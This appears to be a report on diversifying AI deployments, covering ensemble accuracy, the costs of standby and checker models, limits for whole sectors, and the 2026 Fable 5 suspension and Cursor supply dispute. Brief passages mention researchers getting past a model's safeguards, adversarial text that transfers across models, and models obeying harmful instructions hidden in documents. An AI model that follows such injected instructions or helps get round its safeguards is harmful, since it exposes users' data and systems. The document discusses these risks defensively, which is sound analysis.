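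Li and colleagues then varied the mixture more than 200 times across three other benchmarks. Better drafts and more varied drafts both improved the combined answer. A typical change in draft quality had 1.4 to 3.2 times as much effect as a typical change in diversity.

In a majority vote, weaker models can cancel the benefit of independent errors. Suppose a model that is right on 90% of questions votes with two equally accurate but weaker models, and all their errors are independent. The vote beats the best model only if the weaker two are each right more than 75% of the time. If they are each right 70% of the time, the vote is right on 86.8% of questions, and at 85% it is right on 95.2%. If all three models fail on the same 5% of questions and their errors are independent on the rest, the weaker two each need about 77% accuracy for the vote to beat the best model, and at 85% they raise the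 vote's accuracy to only 93.0%.

Chen found both effects in newer models. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote was on average two percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on easier questions and ten points less accurate on harder ones. Chen then chose six models with fairly similar accuracy (74% to 86.5%). Three different models from this set beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

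The table sets these results beside two other comparisons by Li and colleagues.

| Test | Accuracy or score of single models | One model repeated | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Li and colleagues) | 53.1 for the best, 25.4 to 43.9 for the rest | 65.7 | 59.1 |
| General knowledge, two models (Li and colleagues) | 66.4 and 66.2 | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| Knowledge, code and mathematics, three specialists (Li and colleagues) | 54.7, 52.1 and 50.6 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
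| Harder multiple-choice questions (Chen) | 74 to 86.5 | – | 2.7 points higher than repeating |
| Competition mathematics (Chen) | Matched | – | 2.0 points higher, not significant |

The results are compatible, because mixing helps when the gain from different errors exceeds the loss from weaker answers. The same trade-off sets the threshold in Belgaid's model of farms. Repeating the best AI model did much better than mixing when the models were far apart in quality, but when they were close, the difference was small and could favor either approach. Chen's 2.7-point advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 depending on how the data were split, and Chen describes the benefit as "supported in one regime, not established".

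In the third row, each model was the best at one of the three subjects, and mixing helped because the system had no advance information about which subject would come next. Repeatedly running the best model for each subject scored 62.7, higher than any mixture. An operator who knows what kind of question is coming therefore gains more from choosing the best model for it than from mixing models.

The two studies also combined answers differently. Chen's ceiling applies to systems that select one of the models' answers. A model that rewrites several drafts can, in principle, correct an error they all contain, so the ceiling doesn't apply to it.

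These scores measure average accuracy, which is only one reason to have a second model. Repeating a model gives no protection if its provider has an outage or withdraws it. It also does little about mistakes the model makes consistently. In Chen's comparison, the correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for answers from different models.

### What combining costs

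Repeating and mixing both need several answers to every question. The method that Li and colleagues tested makes six requests for drafts and a seventh to combine them. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose every model costs $2 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes, and that a question has 500 tokens and an answer has 1,000. One answer then costs 1.1 cents, and six drafts cost 6.6 cents. The combining model reads the question and all six drafts and writes the final answer for another 2.3 cents. The total is 8.9 cents, about eight times the cost of one answer.

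If combining answers raises accuracy by five percentage points, roughly the gain from repetition in the general-knowledge test, it prevents 50 errors per 1,000 questions for an extra $78, or about $1.60 per error. That is cheap for medical advice but probably not for film recommendations. A mixture can cost less than repeating the strongest model if the other models are cheaper, but cheaper models are often weaker.

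Users also wait longer. The six drafts can run at the same time, but the combining model has to wait for the slowest. If a request takes 10 seconds nine times out of ten and 30 seconds otherwise, a single answer takes 12 seconds on average. At least one of six drafts is slow 47% of the time, so the drafts take 19 seconds on average. Combining them adds another 12, for a total of about 31.

A cascade can cut the cost by using the expensive model on only some questions. Chen asked the inexpensive GPT-5-nano each question five times and used the agreement among its answers to decide which questions to pass to Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5-nano was right on 74.8% of questions and Opus on 92.1%. For the same budget, this cascade was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than one that chose questions for Opus at random. But if GPT-5-nano gives the same wrong answer five times, nothing in its answers shows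 that the question should go to Opus.

### Many employers with different models

Operators can each use a different model instead of combining several. Kim and colleagues simulated this for hiring. They had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and assumed that each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants.

If 20 employers with the same job description all use one model, they interview the same 25% of applicants, and the other 75% get no interview anywhere. If the employers ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each simulated employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, which is far fewer than with one model but far more than with independent random rankings. Some of those 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

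More interviews do not create more jobs, so Hedden and Raghavan's reply about exclusion applies here. Kim and colleagues ran a second simulation with half as many employers as applicants, in which each employer hired one person. Applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they preferred when all employers used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

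Employers did worst when they all used the same model, which left more of the best applicants without a job. This agrees with the theory that independent errors help firms as a group. Employers did best when each used a recent model from one of the five companies. These models had more similar errors than models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost diversity. Employers still used several suppliers, so the result favours mixing accurate models over mixing models chosen at random.

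The shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. When employers ranked people at random, someone who applied for 30 jobs was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied for one. When employers all used the same model, that person was about twice as likely to be hired.

Kim and colleagues used few résumés in the simulation and identified the best applicants from their own ratings of 450 pairs of résumés and jobs, which they acknowledge are subjective. Real employers would also give their models different instructions, which might make the rankings less alike. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but Kim and colleagues found little research on whether different employers' algorithms reject the same people.

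## How could AI deployments be diversified, and what would each way cost?

A company that relies on one AI model can get wrong answers from it or lose access to it. A second model may help with both problems, but a cheaper arrangement is sometimes enough. The table lists five arrangements in rough order of cost, each with a precedent from another industry.

| Arrangement | Precedent | Failure it covers | Failure it misses | Main cost |
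|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tested plan to switch supplier | The plans EU banks must have for leaving a critical supplier | A long interruption, or a supplier that withdraws with notice | The first hours or days, and wrong answers | Staff time for tests |
| An earlier version kept ready | The older A320 software that airlines reinstalled | A bad update | A supplier's outage, and faults in both versions | Repeated tests, and lost improvements |
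| A second model used for a small share of the work | Backup sites that clearing organisations use on real business days | A sudden interruption at one supplier | Anything that stops both suppliers | Adapting the work to two models, and weaker answers on that share |
| A different model that checks important decisions | The monitoring channel in an A320 flight computer | Mistakes that only one model makes | Mistakes that both models make | People to settle disagreements |
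| A limit on how much of a sector may use one model | The EU rule that moves some euro clearing out of London | Failure of many organisations at once | Mistakes that different models share | Weaker models for some users, and enforcement |

### Two supplier decisions in 2026

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was meant for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

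Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after a suspension of about 19 days. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back slightly earlier.

Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* describes the effect in India, where developers and companies had just begun to experiment with the models. It quotes Ashish Tandon, founder of Indusface, who said the suspension removed a technology that people "ran in production". But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it. Customers could also return to the models they had used until 9 June, because the order did not cover Anthropic's earlier models, such as Claude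 Opus 4.8, or models from other companies.

Buying Fable 5 through a second cloud company would not have helped, because the order applied to the model itself. A different model might also have been restricted. The government acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities in its tests. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was not unusually dangerous. If its claim is true, the government could have restricted a customer's backup model for the same reason.

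The other case involved Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. OpenAI said Elon Musk's companies had violated contracts before, so it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. The notice of about 11 weeks was the longest the contract allowed, but OpenAI would supply no new models in the meantime.

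Most of Cursor's customers had little to lose from OpenAI's decision to pull its models. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said those models served about 5% of user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its own models in Cursor. Programmers could also have bought access directly from OpenAI and connected it to Cursor, though *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warns that this would not have restored every feature.

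Nobody lost a model they already had. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. (SpaceX had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build.) The agreement also added Astra, the new model that OpenAI had withheld. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, it includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

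Neither supplier had a technical fault, so a record of past outages would not have helped customers predict these events. Fable 5's users had almost no notice, while Cursor's had about 11 weeks.

### A tested plan to switch

With 11 weeks' notice, a company can change suppliers without keeping a second model ready if it has a list of every place where it uses the model, a second contract, and a set of its own tasks with known answers to test the replacement. The list is harder to make than it sounds. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that companies build models into internal tools, agents and systems that forward requests automatically. A system that forwards a foreign employee's requests to an export-controlled model could also break the law.

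Even switching between models from the same supplier can require software changes. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, requires a particular interface when it uses other software. It also lacks a setting that GPT-5 accepted. A test that only checks whether the new model responds would miss such problems. Similarly, Spain's hydroelectric plants passed their start-up tests, but some of them later failed to restart the grid.

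Customers still need a plan for losing their AI supplier, because the law gives them little protection. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) explains that EU cloud customers can leave a supplier on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. But these rules don't protect customers whose supplier drops them, and it is unsettled whether access to an AI model counts as a cloud service.

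The main cost is practicing the switch. Suppose two engineers each spend two weeks testing it, twice a year, and a week of one engineer's time costs $3,000 (illustrative figures). The tests then cost $24,000 a year. They also show how long a switch takes, which determines whether the company needs anything more expensive.

### An earlier version

If an update makes a model worse, the simplest remedy is to go back to the previous version, as airlines did with the A320. Users of a hosted AI model can do this only while the supplier keeps the old version running.

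OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and plans to withdraw it from its API on 11 December 2026, 16 months later. TecAdmin reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice. After that date, requests to GPT-5 will return an error, and versions that customers have fine-tuned will stop working too. A company can move its backup to the next version before each shutdown, but it has to repeat its tests each time.

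Google, by contrast, redirects requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Software continues to work, but its answers, speed and costs can change. A company could therefore believe it had an old version in reserve when it was using a new one.

Safeguards can also change without a new model version. When Fable 5 returned, it had a stricter filter that blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Customers who preferred the original filter couldn't keep it, because filtering happens on Anthropic's side.

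An open model, which a company downloads and runs itself, is the only backup that no supplier can withdraw. Renting eight suitable chips around the clock, at an illustrative $2 an hour each, would cost about $140,000 a year. As with a spare power station, the company would pay this whether or not it needed the backup, whereas a hosted standby costs very little until someone uses it. Nieboer accepts in *Build for the Off Switch* that private systems use computers less efficiently than large shared data centres, but thinks the extra control may be worth it for companies that fear losing access.

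### The price of second best

An open model is usually less capable than the best hosted one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. It also found that the best model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks.

A company that stays with one supplier will therefore often be using the second-best model anyway. Frequent changes in which supplier leads suggest that the top suppliers are close in quality, and the smaller the gap, the less performance a company gives up by diversifying. In Belgaid's model of farms, an alternative that is 5% worse is worth using once joint harm exceeds 2.5% of private harm, if the two systems' shared errors are unrelated.

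But a four-month lag doesn't show how much worse a model is at a particular job. The lag may not matter to a company that summarises emails, but may matter a lot to one that looks for faults in complicated software. BridgeMind, a group that tests coding models, reported that Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return, and blamed the filter for sending too many tasks to Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* says nobody has independently verified these results. They may reflect interruptions to the tests as well as a difference between the models.

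An alternative model can also be cheaper. In July 2026, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). In December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10, a fifth as much. Companies that use the strongest model for everything may be paying for quality that some of their work does not need.

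### What a standby model is worth

A standby model prevents a loss only during an interruption, and only if it works itself. Its expected benefit per year is

p × d × L × (1 − g) × (1 − f).

Here p is the chance of an interruption in a year, d is the number of days without a model that the standby would prevent, and L is the loss per day with no model. The performance gap, g, is the share of the model's daily value that the company loses when it uses the standby, and f is the chance that the standby is unavailable too.

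Suppose an interruption comes once every five years and would cost the company $50,000 a day. The standby does work worth 20% less than the main model's, has a 10% chance of being unavailable at the same time, and costs $60,000 a year to adapt and test. These figures are illustrative. The interruption lasts 19 days, as the suspension of Fable 5 did. If the company's only alternative were to wait for its model to return, the standby's yearly benefit would be 0.2 × 19 × $50,000 × 0.8 × 0.9, or $136,800, more than twice its cost.

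However, few companies would wait 19 days, since other models are for sale. The table compares the standby with what the company might do instead, assuming it would end up using the same second model either way.

| What the company would do without a standby | Days saved | Yearly benefit if f is 10% | Yearly benefit if f is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the main model to return | 19 | $136,800 | $76,000 |
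| Find and adapt another model in ten days | 10 | $72,000 | $40,000 |
| Follow a tested plan that takes two days | 2 | $14,400 | $8,000 |

At $60,000 a year, the standby pays for itself if the alternative is a ten-day search, but not if the company already has a good two-day plan. With that plan, the loss would have to be about $208,000 a day to justify the standby.

Short outages strengthen the case for a standby. A service that runs around the clock and is available 99.7% of the time is down for about 26 hours a year. If those hours come in many short outages, a two-day plan doesn't help, but a standby that takes over immediately saves about another $39,000. That brings its total benefit over the plan to about $54,000, still slightly below its cost. A company that lost $60,000 a day would find it worthwhile.

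The result depends heavily on p, and there is almost no evidence for its value. Compared with a ten-day search, the standby breaks even if a long interruption comes once every six years. The Fable 5 suspension is a single event, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes its settlement as a "fragile truce".

The value of f is also uncertain, and the last column shows its effect. At 50%, the standby no longer pays for itself even compared with a ten-day search. Two models could stop together because they run in the same cloud or fall under the same government order. The second supplier could run out of computers if everyone switched to it at once. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic limited it to half of subscribers' weekly allowance for a few days. An Anthropic engineer said the company would restore it to normal plans when "capacity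 allows", according to Android Authority. A hosted standby is cheap while idle partly because the supplier does not reserve computers for it. A company should therefore rate its standby by how likely it is to work during an interruption, as PJM does with power plants in a shortage.

### Keeping the second model in use

Regular use shows whether a standby still works, but the performance gap then costs money every day. If the company in the example gives the second model 5% of its work, a 20% gap costs 5% × 20% × $50,000 × 365, or $182,500 a year, which is more than the standby saves in any row of the table. A 2% gap would cost $18,250. It therefore makes sense to give the second model the tasks it does nearly as well as the first.

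The company can also send a sample of its requests to both models, use only the main model's answers and compare the two sets afterwards. Suppose it has ten million requests a year, each with 500 tokens to read and 1,000 to write. At Fable 5's price, the main model costs $550,000. Running GPT-6.2 Sol on a 5% sample adds only $5,500, plus the cost of checking the answers. The comparison shows how often the two models make the same mistakes, but not whether the second supplier could suddenly handle the other 95% of requests. To test that, the company would need to move all its work to the second supplier for a day, as some clearing organisations have done with their backup sites.

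Cursor already offered models from several suppliers because its customers wanted a choice of model. A tool like this gives its users a second model at little extra cost. But the tool becomes a shared component, and if it fails, its users may lose every model at once.

### A different model as a checker

None of these standby arrangements catches a wrong answer that looks right. For important decisions, a company can also put the question to a second, different model and send any disagreement to a person, much as an A320 flight computer compares its two channels.

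Suppose a model makes 10,000 important decisions a year and gets 5% wrong, or 500. A cheaper checker gets 8% wrong and makes the same mistake on 200 of those 500 cases. The models disagree on the other 300 and on 600 cases that only the checker gets wrong. If a person reviews each of the 900 disagreements for $20 and always finds the right answer, catching the 300 errors costs $18,000, or $60 each. Running the checker costs only about $110 at GPT-6.2 Sol's price. These error rates and review costs are illustrative, but in most such arrangements human review is likely to cost far more than the second model.

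If the models share 400 of the 500 errors, the company catches only 100, at $100 each. The models also disagree less often, so the company spends less on reviews and a poor checker can look efficient. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, warns that shared failure can look exactly like successful confirmation. It suggests treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign.

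Gradient Institute also recommends human reviewers and fixed rules alongside differently trained models. A rule that blocks payments above a certain amount is far less capable than an AI model, but it shares none of the model's training data. The Boeing 777's simpler backup controls give the same kind of protection. A rule also costs almost nothing to run, so when mistakes are easy to define, it may be a better first check than a second model.

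### Limits for a whole sector

Companies that buy all these protections can still fail together if they choose the same main model and the same backup. A regulator could limit the share of a sector that depends on one model, as Geer and colleagues suggested for operating systems in critical industries.

Suppose 100 banks each gain $10 million a year from the best model, and the alternative is worth 5% less. If the limit makes half of them use the alternative, it costs $25 million a year. Suppose also that a failure at all 100 banks at once does $1 billion more harm than two separate failures, each at half of the banks. The limit then breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a joint failure by 2.5 percentage points. These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out the cost of enforcing the limit.

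Enforcement would be difficult because the regulator would have to decide what counts as one model. Many products use another company's model, and two brands can behave almost identically, as Kim and colleagues found with models from Google and Writer. A limit based on brand names could therefore make banks pay for a second product that adds little protection. The best model also changes so often that many banks might want to switch to a new one at the same time, and someone would have to decide which banks could switch.

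The evidence for the benefits comes from small experiments and simulations. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 models, then repeatedly trained the models on the group's own output. The single model did best at first because it had the most data, but over ten rounds, groups of four had the best average performance. Diversity therefore reduced quality early on but slowed the later decline. This is a different benefit from making models less likely to fail together. The models also had only about 125 million to 355 million parameters, far fewer than commercial systems probably have.

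*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student's entry for a risk-management prize at Cambridge, simulates a firm with 200 employees. Uncontrolled use of AI cut average errors by 38% but raised the worst quarterly losses by 56%, because employees more often made the same mistakes as each other. Spreading the AI systems across suppliers and parts of the organisation reduced the worst losses by about 15%. Asking employees to form their own judgement before consulting the AI helped more, but required months of changes to how they worked. The simulation is a stress test built on chosen assumptions, not a forecast. Hatmi argues that no firm has an incentive to adopt these measures without regulation, which matches the incentives in the models of farms and banks.

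### What regulators warn about and what they require

For several years, financial authorities have warned about dependence on the same AI models. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, said in June 2024 that firms using the same models could worsen market swings by acting alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a flaw in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge risk at the same time. An earlier survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that three companies made up 44% of the model suppliers that British financial firms named.

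In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from many countries, listed dependence on a few suppliers among the main risks of AI. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks and lacked good data. Without a record of which firms use which model for what, a regulator couldn't enforce a limit on this dependence.

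The legal duties are much narrower than the warnings. EU and British rules already make banks plan for losing a critical supplier, so a bank that relies on an AI model for a critical function should have the first of the five arrangements. Neither set of rules requires a second model or limits how many banks may use the same one. The EU's AI Act lists backup systems as one way to make high-risk AI systems robust, but doesn't require them.

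Governments can also cause interruptions, as the Fable 5 order showed. One way to reduce that risk is to agree in advance when a flaw is serious enough to justify a suspension. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scoring system for techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It would rate how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to find and use. A clear standard could protect every customer more cheaply than thousands of standby models. But the companies are writing it themselves, and no government has to follow it.

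### Where the comparison with other industries breaks down

Aviation uses redundancy to make rare failures extremely rare, but AI models make mistakes often. If two models each get 5% of cases wrong and share a third of those errors, both are wrong on about one case in 60. The FAA limits a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion flight hours. Adding a second model can't make errors that rare, so a company that needs aviation's level of safety has to limit what the models can do.

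Frequent mistakes make it easier to measure how often models fail together. Regulators would need hundreds of millions of engine-hours to see how often one cause stops both engines of an aircraft. Under the same assumptions, a company that grades 1,000 AI answers would find about 50 errors by the first model, about 17 of which the second model shares. That is enough for a rough estimate on ordinary work. It is little help in estimating the risk of a rare disaster, for which AI companies, like aircraft manufacturers, would need far more data.

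Because AI companies train their models on much of the same text, separate suppliers protect better against outages than against wrong answers.

Using several suppliers also creates more places to attack. If each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of leaking a customer's data in a year, and both hold the same data, the chance of a leak is almost 4%. When either model can approve a payment, an attacker only has to fool the weaker one. Requiring both to approve is safer, but the same trick may work on both. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere found in 2023 that text designed to defeat the safeguards of open models sometimes worked on commercial ones.

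For some uses, choosing the safest model matters more than using different models. Suppose the best model obeys harmful instructions hidden in a document in 1% of attacks, and the alternative does so in 5%. Moving half the users to the alternative would triple the number of successful attacks. Under Belgaid's condition, moving even the first few users is worthwhile only if joint harm is more than twice private harm. That is unlikely if each attack steals one customer's files, but possible if one attack could stop many banks at once.
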